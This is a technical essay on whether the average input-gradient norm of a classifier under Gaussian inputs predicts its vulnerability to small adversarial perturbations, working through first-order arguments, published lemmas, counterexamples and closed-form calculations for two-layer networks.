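# Average input-gradient norm as a proxy for adversarial generalisation: the heuristic case for it and its limits

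## What the average gradient norm is meant to measure

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model classifies it differently. For example, a network that recognises a photograph may get it wrong after an attacker shifts every pixel by a fraction of a per cent of its range, using the model to choose the direction of each shift. A model is robust if such changes do little to reduce its accuracy. Some researchers use the average input-gradient norm as a substitute for measuring robustness directly because it takes less computation. It measures how steep the model's output is around a typical input. They reason that where the output is steep, a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

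The simplest setting is a classifier with two classes. It computes a real-valued score f(x) from an input x, and the sign of the score gives the class. The input is a list of d coordinates (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), and the attacker adds a perturbation v, a list of the same length. The attack budget ε is the largest norm that v may have. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define an adversarial example as any point within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class from x.

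Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The max norm of v is the largest change to any one coordinate, so a max-norm budget lets the attacker move every pixel by up to ε at once. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, so under an L2 budget a big change to one pixel leaves less for the others. Budgets are small in either case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) uses a max-norm budget of 0.5% of the pixel range in some tests, and *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) uses 8/255, about 3%.

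The input gradient ∇f(x) is the list of partial derivatives of the score with respect to the coordinates of x, with the network's weights held fixed. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Adding a small v to x changes the score by roughly ∇f(x)·v, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The attacker wants this sum to be large, and the dual norm of ∇f(x) is the largest value it can take when v has norm at most 1.

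Suppose there are only two coordinates and g = (3, −4). With an L2 budget of 1, the attacker does best by pushing straight along the gradient, v = (0.6, −0.8), for a gain of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. That is the L2 norm of g, and in general L2 is its own dual. With a max-norm budget of 1, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full amount, so v = (1, −1) and the gain is 3 + 4 = 7. That is the L1 norm of g (the sum of absolute values), which is the dual of the max norm. If the budget falls to 0.1, the gains fall to 0.5 and 0.7. If the signs in v = (±1, ±1) are instead chosen at random, the change in score is 7, 1, −1 or −7, which averages to zero. For Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the defining feature of adversarial noise is that the coordinates' contributions add up, whereas those of random noise would tend to cancel.

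### Two gaps that share a name

To say how much an attack hurts, one needs a loss, a penalty ℓ(f(x), y) for giving the score f(x) to an input whose true class is y. The clean risk is the expected loss on fresh inputs that nobody has tampered with. The adversarial risk is the expected loss when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each input separately:

clean risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

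adversarial risk = E[max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + v), y)]

Both expectations are taken over the whole population of inputs and labels. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) call their difference the adversarial gap in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. It can't be negative, because the attacker can choose v = 0. If the loss counts mistakes, the gap is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that an attacker within the budget can turn into errors. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the same difference "boundary risk". Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call the average increase in loss "adversarial damage", and use "adversarial vulnerability" for the probability that some permitted perturbation changes the predicted class. The vulnerability is never smaller than the damage measured in mistakes, because it also counts changes to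 inputs that the classifier already had wrong. The two are equal for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs.

The robust generalisation gap, by contrast, compares error under attack on different data. Kim and colleagues define it as the error under attack on the population minus the error under attack on the training set. In practice, test data stand in for the population. The gap can be wide. Some of the 1,344 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, withstood the attack on every training image, but none withstood it on more than 65% of the test images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the gap equivalently as training accuracy minus test accuracy, both under attack.

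Neither gap determines the other. If an attacker can defeat a classifier on every input, the classifier's error under attack is 100% on both the training and test data. Its robust generalisation gap is therefore zero, while its adversarial gap is as large as its clean accuracy allows. Another classifier might memorise its training set and get 30% of new inputs wrong, but never change its answer within the budget around any input. Its adversarial gap would be zero and its robust generalisation gap would be 30 points.

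A claim that some number is a proxy for "adversarial generalisation" could refer to any of several quantities, because papers use the term and similar ones differently. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) uses "adversarial generalization gap" for the difference between training and test. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses "adversarial generalization error" for the adversarial risk itself, with nothing subtracted. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), the "generalization gap" is the gap between a robust model and a standard one.

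The first-order argument for the gradient norm compares f(x + v) with f(x), the same model's outputs at the same input with and without an attack. This comparison doesn't involve a training set, so the argument applies to the adversarial gap but not to the robust generalisation gap. Using the gradient norm as a guide to the latter requires other evidence.

### Why anyone wants a proxy

The adversarial risk is hard to compute because of the maximum inside the expectation. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, which are networks built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(0, t). No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, so a general method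 for finding adversarial perturbations would also find assignments that make a formula true. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a related hardness result for the worst-case loss.

These are worst-case theorems about networks that nobody would train, and heuristic searches often do well. For small networks on two image datasets, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of seven heuristic attacks overestimated the true distance to the nearest change of class by only 2% to 5% on average. But an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so it gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Attacks also take time. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the loss in small steps and projects the perturbation back inside the budget after each step, and every step needs a new gradient. Kim and colleagues chose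 ten steps of PGD for their networks partly because AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, would have needed so much computation.

Computing a gradient norm takes one backward pass per input, the same operation that a single PGD step needs. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) emphasises that, once its method has estimated some constants for the whole model, a robustness estimate for an image takes only one evaluation of the model and one of the gradient. For theorists, the easier mathematics may matter even more, because a network's gradient has a formula and its worst perturbation rarely does. For simple networks and convenient inputs, theorists can calculate the expected size of the gradient exactly.

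Because an attacker looks for the worst case, the obvious alternative to an average is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of f between any two inputs. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that small perturbations have small effects everywhere. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that a large one is almost uninformative, since the steep region may be so small that no realistic input falls into it. Suppose the gradient norm is 1 for 99% of inputs and 100 for the remaining 1%. Then the Lipschitz constant is at least 100, while the average gradient norm is 1.99. The root-mean-square gradient norm, which Dohmatob chose, weights the steep inputs more heavily and comes to about 10. None of the three is the right measure in general, and the average is the least sensitive to a rare but severe weakness.

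Researchers still link large gradients to adversarial vulnerability. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists large input–output Jacobians (matrices that collect the gradients of all of a network's outputs) among the explanations of vulnerability in the literature. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues found that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning had smaller input gradients. One small network trained this way had 56% accuracy under PGD, against 5% after ordinary training. Yet perturbations computed on ordinary networks still worked against the new ones, so adversarial examples remained despite the smaller gradients.

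### Where the formula comes from

In the form that gives this topic its name, the proxy is

E[‖∇f(x)‖∗], with x drawn from N(0, I)

where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm and N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian distribution, under which every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are images, a sample from it looks like television static.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) give the formula in an appendix to *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*. In Remark A.1, they attribute to the 2019 paper by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues a "heuristic argument" for using this average, which they also call "the average local Lipschitz constant", as "a proxy for the adversarial generalization". The formula is not in the 2019 paper, at least not in this form, although a quick reading of the remark could suggest that it is.

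Simon-Gabriel and colleagues average the dual norm of the loss gradient over inputs from an unspecified distribution P. In their experiments, the inputs are real images, mostly from CIFAR-10, rather than Gaussian samples. They set out to explain damage and vulnerability, as defined above, rather than "adversarial generalization". They argue from a first-order Taylor expansion that an attack of size ε raises the loss at x by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. This argument can fairly be called heuristic for attacks of realistic size, where they concede that higher-order terms could dominate. They tested it on convolutional networks trained in several different ways and found a nearly functional relation between the average loss-gradient norm and measured vulnerability.

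That relation is evidence about loss gradients on images and does not automatically carry over to score gradients. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With two classes, the size of its gradient is the size of the score gradient multiplied by the probability given to the wrong class, a special case of an identity in the 2019 appendix. If the score gradient has dual norm 7 at two inputs, the loss gradient has norm 3.5 at the one where the classifier is undecided and 0.07 at the one where it is 99% sure of the correct class. As a classifier grows more confident, its average loss gradient can therefore shrink while its average score gradient stays the same or rises.

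Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) study regression in which a two-layer network has to reproduce a quadratic function of its input. They assume that inputs follow N(0, I), as earlier theoretical work did. (In Dohmatob's 2021 paper, inputs were uniform on a sphere.) The Gaussian assumption makes their calculations possible, but the first-order argument doesn't need it, because their lemma linking gradient norms to small attacks holds for any input distribution under which f is differentiable almost everywhere. Their main measure is the root-mean-square gradient norm, whose square is the Dirichlet energy, and they mention the plain average only in the remark.

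In Remark A.1, "adversarial generalization" has to refer to behaviour under attack on the population, because the learner in their model has unlimited data and sees the entire distribution. This leaves no difference between training and test for a proxy to track, so the remark does not support a link between the proxy and the robust generalisation gap.

Getting from the formula to a statement about how a trained classifier will fare under attack on new data takes five steps:

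1. Linearise: replace f near x by its tangent plane, so that the largest change in score within the budget becomes ε times the dual norm of ∇f(x).
2. Average: let the mean of that quantity over all inputs stand for the individual inputs, some of which may be far steeper than others.
3. Assume Gaussian inputs: compute the mean over samples from N(0, I) in place of the data that the classifier will meet.
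4. Pass from score to decision: treat a large possible change in the score as a likely change of class.
5. Pass from training to test: take a quantity that compares attack with no attack as a guide to how much robustness is lost between the training data and new data.

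## The first-order argument, for one input and on average

Linearising around one input and averaging over inputs require only calculus and a little integration theory. The result for one input holds for any score that has a gradient at that input. The result for the average needs an extra condition, which Dohmatob and Bietti leave out. Without it, the average gradient norm can be zero even when tiny attacks change the score a great deal.

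### One input

Write Δ(x; ε) for the largest change in score that an attacker can cause at x:

Δ(x; ε) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + v) − f(x)|

In Lemma A.4, Dohmatob and Bietti prove that if f is differentiable at x, then

Δ(x; ε) = ε‖∇f(x)‖∗ + o(ε)

where o(ε) is a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. The proof is short. Differentiability at x means that f(x + v) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + r(v), where |r(v)|/‖v‖ goes to zero as v does. Let η(ε) be the largest value of |r(v)|/‖v‖ within the budget, so that η(ε) also goes to zero. The linear part, ∇f(x)·v, can reach ε‖∇f(x)‖∗ and no more, by the definition of the dual norm. The remainder can add at most εη(ε) to that or take away as much. So

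ε‖∇f(x)‖∗ − εη(ε) ≤ Δ(x; ε) ≤ ε‖∇f(x)‖∗ + εη(ε)

and dividing by ε leaves the dual norm in the limit. The argument uses differentiability only at x itself, so f may have kinks elsewhere.

Let g be the gradient at x. The perturbation v that maximises the linear term g·v depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget of ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·v ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, with equality when v points along g, so the attacker chooses v = εg/‖g‖₂. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker can choose each coordinate separately. Each product gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ is ε or −ε, whichever has the sign of gᵢ, so the attacker chooses v = ε·sign(g) and gains ε‖g‖₁. A pixel with a derivative of 0.001 then moves as far as a pixel with a derivative of 10. When applied to the loss, this one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang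 and colleagues, 2023) derives both it and PGD as special cases of a more general attack.

In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average L1 and L2 norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional across networks, whichever training method was used. The two dual norms therefore ranked those networks almost identically, though in principle they could rank networks differently.

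For example, the score f(x) = x₁²/2 has gradient (x₁, 0, …, 0), whose dual norm is |x₁| for both kinds of budget. At x₁ = 1, an attacker can raise the score by ε + ε²/2 or lower it by ε − ε²/2. These changes are the same size to first order, so the absolute value in Δ makes no difference. At x₁ = 0 the gradient is zero, but an attacker can still raise the score by ε²/2. A zero gradient at an input therefore rules out a change proportional to ε, but not smaller changes.

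### From the score to the loss

Lemma 2 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues states this result for the loss, with the loss gradient in place of the score gradient and the true class held fixed. For an attack measured in the L_r norm, the dual norm is L_s, where 1/r + 1/s = 1. The lemma does not bound the remainder.

The chain rule connects this to the score. With classes y = +1 and y = −1, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is

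ℓ(f(x), y) = log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))

The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score f(x) is −y·p, where p = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is therefore −y·p·∇f(x), and its dual norm is p‖∇f(x)‖∗. To first order, the perturbation that most increases the loss is also the one that moves the score furthest away from the true class.

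Since p is always below 1, the logistic loss never changes by more than the score does. The adversarial gap in logistic loss is therefore at most the mean of Δ(x; ε), for any budget. A small gap does not imply small score changes, because p may be tiny.

When the score is linear, the score version is exact but the loss version is still approximate. Suppose the score's gradient has L1 norm 7, the classifier gets the input right with 99% confidence, and the max-norm budget is 0.1. The worst-case perturbation lowers the score by exactly 0.7. Lemma 2 gives a loss increase of 0.1 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.007, but the actual increase is 0.0101 because p, which starts at 0.01, grows as the score falls.

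The difference is starker for squared loss, (f(x) − y)², whose input gradient, 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), is zero wherever the model fits perfectly. A first-order expansion of the loss predicts no increase there, although an attacker can raise the loss from 0 to Δ(x; ε)², or about ε²‖∇f(x)‖∗². For a nearly perfect regression model, Dohmatob and Bietti approximate the adversarial risk by the mean of Δ(x; ε)², which is why they prefer squared gradients.

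### Averaging over inputs

In Lemma A.3, Dohmatob and Bietti let the inputs follow any distribution, take any norm and any exponent q ≥ 1, and assume only that f is differentiable at almost every input. They then state that, as ε goes to zero,

(E[Δ(x; ε)^q])^(1/q) / ε → (E[‖∇f(x)‖∗^q])^(1/q)

With q = 1, the left side is the mean change in score per unit of budget and the right side is the average gradient norm. This is the formal version of the heuristic argument, and the proxy is the special case with Gaussian inputs. With q = 2 and an L2 budget, the right side is the root-mean-square gradient norm, whose square is the Dirichlet energy. With a max-norm budget instead, it is the root mean square of the gradient's L1 norm. Larger values of q give steep inputs more weight, and as q grows without limit, the right side approaches the largest gradient norm over the distribution.

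For f(x) = x₁²/2 and standard Gaussian inputs, all of this has an exact answer. The attacker does best to push x₁ away from zero by ε, so Δ(x; ε) = ε|x₁| + ε²/2. The mean of |x₁| for a standard normal variable is √(2/π), about 0.798, while the mean of x₁² is 1. So

- the mean change is 0.798ε + ε²/2;
- the average gradient norm is 0.798;
- the root-mean-square gradient norm is 1.

The mean change divided by ε tends to 0.798, as Lemma A.3 predicts for q = 1.

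Lemma A.1 in the same appendix conflicts with this. There Dohmatob and Bietti state that the limit of the mean change divided by ε is the root-mean-square gradient norm, which would make the limit 1. They call Lemma A.1 a direct corollary of Lemma A.3, but Lemma A.3 with q = 2 implies a result about the root-mean-square change, not the mean change. At ε = 0.1 the mean change is 0.0848 and the root-mean-square change is 0.1040. Under the condition discussed below, Lemma A.1 becomes correct if either the right side is changed to the average gradient norm or the left side is changed to use the root-mean-square change.

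This matters more when the gradient norm varies more between inputs. The mean never exceeds the root mean square, and the two are equal only if the gradient norm is the same at almost every input. For x₁²/2, the mean is 20% lower. In the experiments of Dohmatob and Bietti, the target function curves equally in all 450 input dimensions, so its gradient at x is a multiple of x. The length of a Gaussian vector with 450 coordinates varies so little that the two averages differ by less than 0.1%. Their theorems give formulas for the root-mean-square norm, so the slip affects what that norm means for an attacker but not the formulas.

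### A budget for each input, or one to share

The value 1 in Lemma A.1 is correct for a more flexible attacker, who can exceed ε on some inputs as long as the root mean square of the perturbation sizes, taken over all inputs, is at most ε. To first order, this attacker's mean gain is the mean of the product of ‖∇f(x)‖∗ and the size of the perturbation at x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the root-mean-square gradient norm, and the attacker reaches that value by making the size of each perturbation proportional to the gradient norm at its input. For f(x) = x₁²/2, this means moving x₁ by εx₁. The mean gain is then exactly ε + ε²/2, compared with 0.798ε + ε²/2 when every perturbation must stay within ε.

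Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*. They let an adversary replace the input distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance ε. This distance is the smallest p-th power mean of the displacements that turn one distribution into the other. As ε increases from zero, the worst-case expected loss grows at the rate (E[‖∇f‖^q])^(1/q), where f is now the loss and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the rate is the root mean square of the gradient norm. Their theorem covers finite p above 1. Bai and colleagues extend the formula to p = ∞, where q = 1 and no input may move by more than ε. The usual adversarial risk has this fixed budget for each input, so its first-order rate is the average norm of the loss gradient.

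On real classifiers, an attacker who can share a budget across images lowers accuracy noticeably more than one with a fixed budget for each image. Bai and colleagues tested leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. With a max-norm budget of 8/255 for each image, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.7%. It fell to 45.5% when the attacker could share the same nominal budget across images. With an L2 budget of 1/2, the figures were 75.8% and 61.7% respectively. Accuracy counts correct decisions, so it depends on how far images are from a change of class as well as how steep the scores are.

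Sharing a perturbation budget across images makes the attack harder to compute, because the right perturbation size for one image depends on the gradients at all the others. Training a network against such an attacker strictly requires recalculating the root-mean-square gradient norm over the whole training set after every weight update. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the norm from a random tenth of the training set at each batch and kept a moving average.

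In Lemma A.2, Dohmatob and Bietti also consider a more restricted attacker, who must add the same perturbation v to every input. The relevant quantity for this universal perturbation is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ], whereas the Dirichlet energy is the sum of all its eigenvalues. For f(x) = ‖x‖₂²/2 with 3,072 Gaussian coordinates, an attacker who chooses v separately for each input achieves a root-mean-square change of about 55ε. A universal perturbation achieves only about ε, because the gradients point in all directions and no single v aligns well with more than a few of them.

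### The condition that the average needs

To get from one input to the average, Dohmatob and Bietti replace the limit of the mean of Δ(x; ε)^q/ε^q with the mean of its limit. They cite Fubini's theorem, but that theorem is about swapping the order of two integrals, not a limit and an expectation. The usual tool here is the dominated convergence theorem, which requires a function h(x), the same for all small ε, such that Δ(x; ε)/ε ≤ h(x) and h(x)^q has a finite mean.

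If the score is Lipschitz with constant L, then Δ(x; ε) ≤ Lε for every x, so the condition holds with h(x) = L. Bai and colleagues assume in both papers that the loss is Lipschitz. Bartl and colleagues instead assume that the gradient is continuous and grows no faster than a fixed power of ‖x‖, and their proof uses dominated convergence. The score x₁²/2 isn't Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit, but h(x) = |x₁| + 1 works whenever ε ≤ 1.

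Ordinary ReLU networks with fixed weights also meet the condition. Their scores are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces, so L can be the slope of the steepest piece, and a Gaussian input falls on a boundary between pieces with probability zero. The gap in the proof therefore doesn't undermine the averaged statement for these networks, though it does matter for functions with jumps.

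Let f(x) = 1 if x₁ > 0 and f(x) = 0 otherwise. This step function is differentiable except at x₁ = 0, which has probability zero under a Gaussian input. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so its average gradient norm is zero. But an attacker with budget ε can flip the value of f at every input with |x₁| < ε. Those inputs have probability about 0.798ε, so the mean change is also about 0.798ε, as large as for x₁²/2. Yet f satisfies the stated assumptions of Lemma A.3, according to which the mean change divided by ε should tend to zero.

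No suitable h exists for this function. As ε shrinks at a fixed x₁, the ratio Δ(x; ε)/ε climbs to 1/|x₁|, then drops to zero once ε is smaller than |x₁|, and 1/|x₁| has an infinite mean under the Gaussian distribution. With q = 2 the failure is worse, because the root-mean-square change divided by ε grows without limit as ε shrinks. For non-differentiable functions, Dohmatob (2021) suggests replacing the gradient norm with the "strong slope", the steepest rate of descent from x in the limit of small steps. That doesn't help here, since the strong slope of the step function is also zero.

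Smoothness alone is not enough either. A score of one variable with derivative exp(x²/2)/(1 + x²) is continuously differentiable, and its average gradient norm under N(0, 1) is about 1.25, but its mean change is infinite for every positive budget. This is because, as inputs get further from zero, the slope slightly beyond each input grows faster than the Gaussian density at that input shrinks.

In all these failures, the average gradient norm underestimates the mean change in score per unit of budget. It can't overestimate that change in the limit of small budgets, by Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality for limits of non-negative functions. So a high average norm is reliable evidence that small attacks can change the score substantially on average, but reliably inferring from a low one that they can't requires something like a Lipschitz bound.

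Even then, the theorem doesn't reveal how small ε has to be. Replace the jump by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.01. Two ReLU neurons can compute it:

f(x) = 100·max(0, x₁) − 100·max(0, x₁ − 0.01)

This score is Lipschitz with constant 100, so the averaged statement holds. Its average gradient norm is 0.399, because its slope is 100 on about 0.4% of inputs. At ε = 0.001 the mean change is about 10% above the first-order prediction, and at ε = 0.1 it is about twice the prediction. The table compares the three scores at ε = 0.1 with Gaussian inputs.

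| Score | Mean change | ε × average gradient norm | ε × root-mean-square gradient norm | ε × Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁²/2 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.100 | infinite |
| Ramp of width 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.63 | 10 |
| Step at 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

### Average or worst case

The last column of the table shows what can go wrong with the Lipschitz constant. Dohmatob and Bietti make the same point with a quadratic score, f(x) = xᵀBx/2 + c, with B symmetric. Its gradient is Bx. Under Gaussian inputs, the root-mean-square gradient norm is the Frobenius norm of B, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a fair comparison, they compute the Lipschitz constant only within the ball of radius √d, the typical length of a Gaussian input, where it equals √d times the largest absolute eigenvalue of B.

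If B is the identity, both measures equal √d. If B has a single non-zero entry, as for x₁²/2, the root-mean-square norm is 1 and the Lipschitz constant on the ball is √d, about 55 for a small colour image. The slope reaches 55 only where |x₁| = 55, which is 55 standard deviations from the mean. The ball contains such points, but the Gaussian distribution practically never produces them.

Deep networks give a practical reason for the same preference. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Guarantees based on the constant therefore soon become vacuous as layers are added. Proofs that adversarial examples exist also tend to start from typical inputs. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random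 ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that the key step in these proofs is to show that the gradient is large at a fixed or random input, which implies that the Lipschitz constant is large too.

Dohmatob's argument that the steep region may be too small to matter goes too far in suggesting that a score could be perfectly robust in practice if it is constant outside such a region. The ramp is constant on each side of a steep region with probability 0.4%, but its value differs between the two sides. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move about 7% of inputs all the way across. Robustness depends on how many inputs lie within reach of the steep region and how much the score changes there, and the size of the region can be a poor guide to either.

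Two very different classifiers can also have the same average, because the average is insensitive to rare steep inputs. Suppose one classifier has a gradient norm of 2 at every input, while another has a norm of 1 at 98% of inputs and 51 at the remaining 2%. Both have an average gradient norm of 2. To first order, a budget of 0.1 can move every score of the first classifier by 0.2. It can move most of the second classifier's scores by 0.1, but those at the steep inputs by 5.1. If the steep 2% are all of one kind, such as pictures of a particular road sign, the average does not show that an attacker can freely manipulate the classifier's scores on them.

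The root-mean-square norm does separate the two classifiers, at 2 and about 7.3. But the second figure is seven times too high for 98% of inputs and seven times too low for the rest. Dohmatob and Bietti write that a large root-mean-square norm means an adversary can drastically change the output "on average". In this example, the average is large because of the steepest 2% of inputs. An attacker with a shared budget of 0.1 would do best to perturb each steep input by about 0.70 and each of the others by 0.014. Publishing the distribution of gradient norms, or at least its upper percentiles, would reveal the steep group and require no gradients beyond those already computed for the mean.

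Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, objects that global Lipschitz bounds are often far too high and that the first-order estimate is not an upper bound. The ramp shows both problems, since its mean change is 0.079 but the Lipschitz bound is 10 and the first-order estimate is 0.040. Chu's alternative uses the largest rise in loss within each distance of an input and needs neither a gradient nor a Lipschitz constant. But when every input has its own budget, the upper bound is essentially the average of those largest rises, which people use the gradient norm to avoid computing. For shared budgets, Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, adds the next term of the expansion, which brings in curvature. This requires stronger conditions, including that the slope stays away from zero.

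The local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within distance ε of a given input, is an intermediate measure between the average and the global maximum. Multiplying it by ε gives a true upper bound on Δ(x; ε), because the score can't change faster than its steepest slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes CLEVER, a method for estimating this constant. Like the proxy, CLEVER uses gradient norms. It samples them around an input, then uses extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from the largest to the maximum. Because the result is estimated from samples, it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a method for computing guaranteed upper bounds. In its test of two networks, the robustly trained one had both lower local bounds and a lower failure rate under L2 PGD at every budget from 1/256 to 1/2. Two networks are too few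 to establish how closely the bounds track failure rates in general.

Averaging the local constants over inputs still gives a guaranteed bound, but ignores slopes that no input can reach. For x₁²/2 at ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.090 and the actual mean change is 0.085. For the ramp, the bound is 0.84, about ten times the true value, because it assumes that the score could rise at a rate of 100 over the whole distance for every input that can reach the slope.

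## What Gaussian inputs make it possible to calculate

Standard Gaussian inputs often let theorists calculate an average over thousands of coordinates exactly. If x is such an input and w is a fixed vector, then w·x is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖w‖₂². For two fixed vectors, the two values are jointly normal, and their covariance is the inner product of the vectors. A neuron in a network's first layer depends on the input only through one such value, so an average involving two of these neurons is an integral over two variables, even if the input has 3,072 coordinates.

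Closed forms are usually available for the Dirichlet energy, E[‖∇f(x)‖₂²], rather than for the average gradient norm. The squared norm is a sum of products that can be averaged separately, but the norm itself is the square root of that sum, so it can't be averaged term by term. The square root of the energy is still an upper bound on the average L2 gradient norm.

### The energy of a two-layer network

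A two-layer network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = z₁σ(w₁·x) + … + z_mσ(w_m·x) − s

where w_j holds the input weights of neuron j, z_j is its output weight, s is a constant and σ is the activation function. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the vectors z_jσ′(w_j·x)w_j. Its squared length is a double sum over pairs of neurons, and averaging each term gives Lemma 3.1 of Dohmatob and Bietti:

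E[‖∇f(x)‖₂²] = zᵀCz, where C has entries c_jk = (w_j·w_k) E[σ′(w_j·x)σ′(w_k·x)]

For the quadratic activation σ(t) = t², the derivative is 2t, so the expectation is 4(w_j·w_k) and c_jk = 4(w_j·w_k)².

For ReLU, the derivative is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the probability that both neurons are active. Only the part of x in the plane of w_j and w_k matters, and its direction is uniformly random. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, both neurons are active when that direction falls in a wedge of angle π − θ. The probability is (π − θ)/(2π), and

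c_jk = (w_j·w_k)(π − θ)/(2π)

For two ReLU neurons with unit-length weight vectors 60 degrees apart, c₁₁ = c₂₂ = 1/2 and c₁₂ = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If both output weights are 1, the energy is 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/6 = 4/3. If they are 1 and −1, the cross terms change sign and the energy is 2/3. With the quadratic activation, the corresponding energies are 10 and 6.

A direct count confirms the first figure. Both neurons are active for a third of inputs, where the gradient is w₁ + w₂, with squared length 3. Exactly one is active for another third, where the squared length is 1. The energy is therefore 3/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. The same count gives an average gradient norm of (√3 + 1)/3, or 0.91, while the square root of the energy is 1.15. But the count has to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons, and there can be 2^m of these, whereas the matrix C has only m² entries.

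The average norm has a simple formula in some cases. If f(x) = xᵀBx with B symmetric, the gradient is 2Bx, and each coordinate is normal. Against a max-norm attacker, the average gradient norm is therefore 2√(2/π), about 1.6, times the sum of the lengths of B's rows.

For deeper networks with random weights, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output on Gaussian inputs by passing an approximate distribution through the layers instead of running samples. The paper did not show that the method works for gradient norms, and the Alignment Research Center's summary of its work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, leaves trained networks as an open problem.

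### Bounds that hold for any score

Some facts about Gaussian inputs hold for any sufficiently smooth network. The most useful comes from the Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t. Under a standard normal distribution, any two of them are uncorrelated, and every function with finite variance is a sum of multiples of them. With several inputs, products of these polynomials, one for each input, have the same properties.

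The derivative of the Hermite polynomial of degree k is k times the one of degree k − 1, and the mean square of the polynomial of degree k is k!. The energy of the degree-k polynomial is therefore k² × (k − 1)!, which is k times its variance. Writing V_k for the variance of the degree-k part of a score,

- variance of f = V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …
- energy of f = V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …

The energy can't be smaller than the variance. This is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, and Kabluchko (2026) proves it this way in *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis*. The two are equal only when the score is linear plus a constant, and a score that oscillates rapidly has far more energy than variance. *Stability of Gaussian Poincaré inequalities and Heisenberg Uncertainty Principle with monimial weights* (2025) shows that the energy exceeds the variance by at least half the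 mean squared distance between the gradient and its average. A score with little more energy than variance must therefore have nearly the same gradient at most inputs.

The inequality matters for robustness because it means any score that varies between inputs must be steep somewhere. If the score's variance is 1, its root-mean-square gradient norm is at least 1, whatever the architecture or training method.

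Stein's identity gives a lower bound on the average gradient norm itself:

E[∇f(x)] = E[x f(x)]

It follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density at t is −t times the density. The average length of a set of vectors is at least the length of their average, so

E[‖∇f(x)‖∗] ≥ ‖E[x f(x)]‖∗

for either kind of attack budget. The right side uses only the network's outputs, so one can estimate it without access to gradients. For the two ReLU neurons above, it gives 0.87 when both output weights are 1, against a true average of 0.91. But the bound detects only a consistent slope. For x₁²/2, the positive and negative slopes cancel and the bound is 0, although the average gradient norm is 0.798.

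These results, like the averaged first-order argument, apply to ReLU networks but fail for scores with jumps. For example, the step function from the previous section has variance 1/4 but energy 0.

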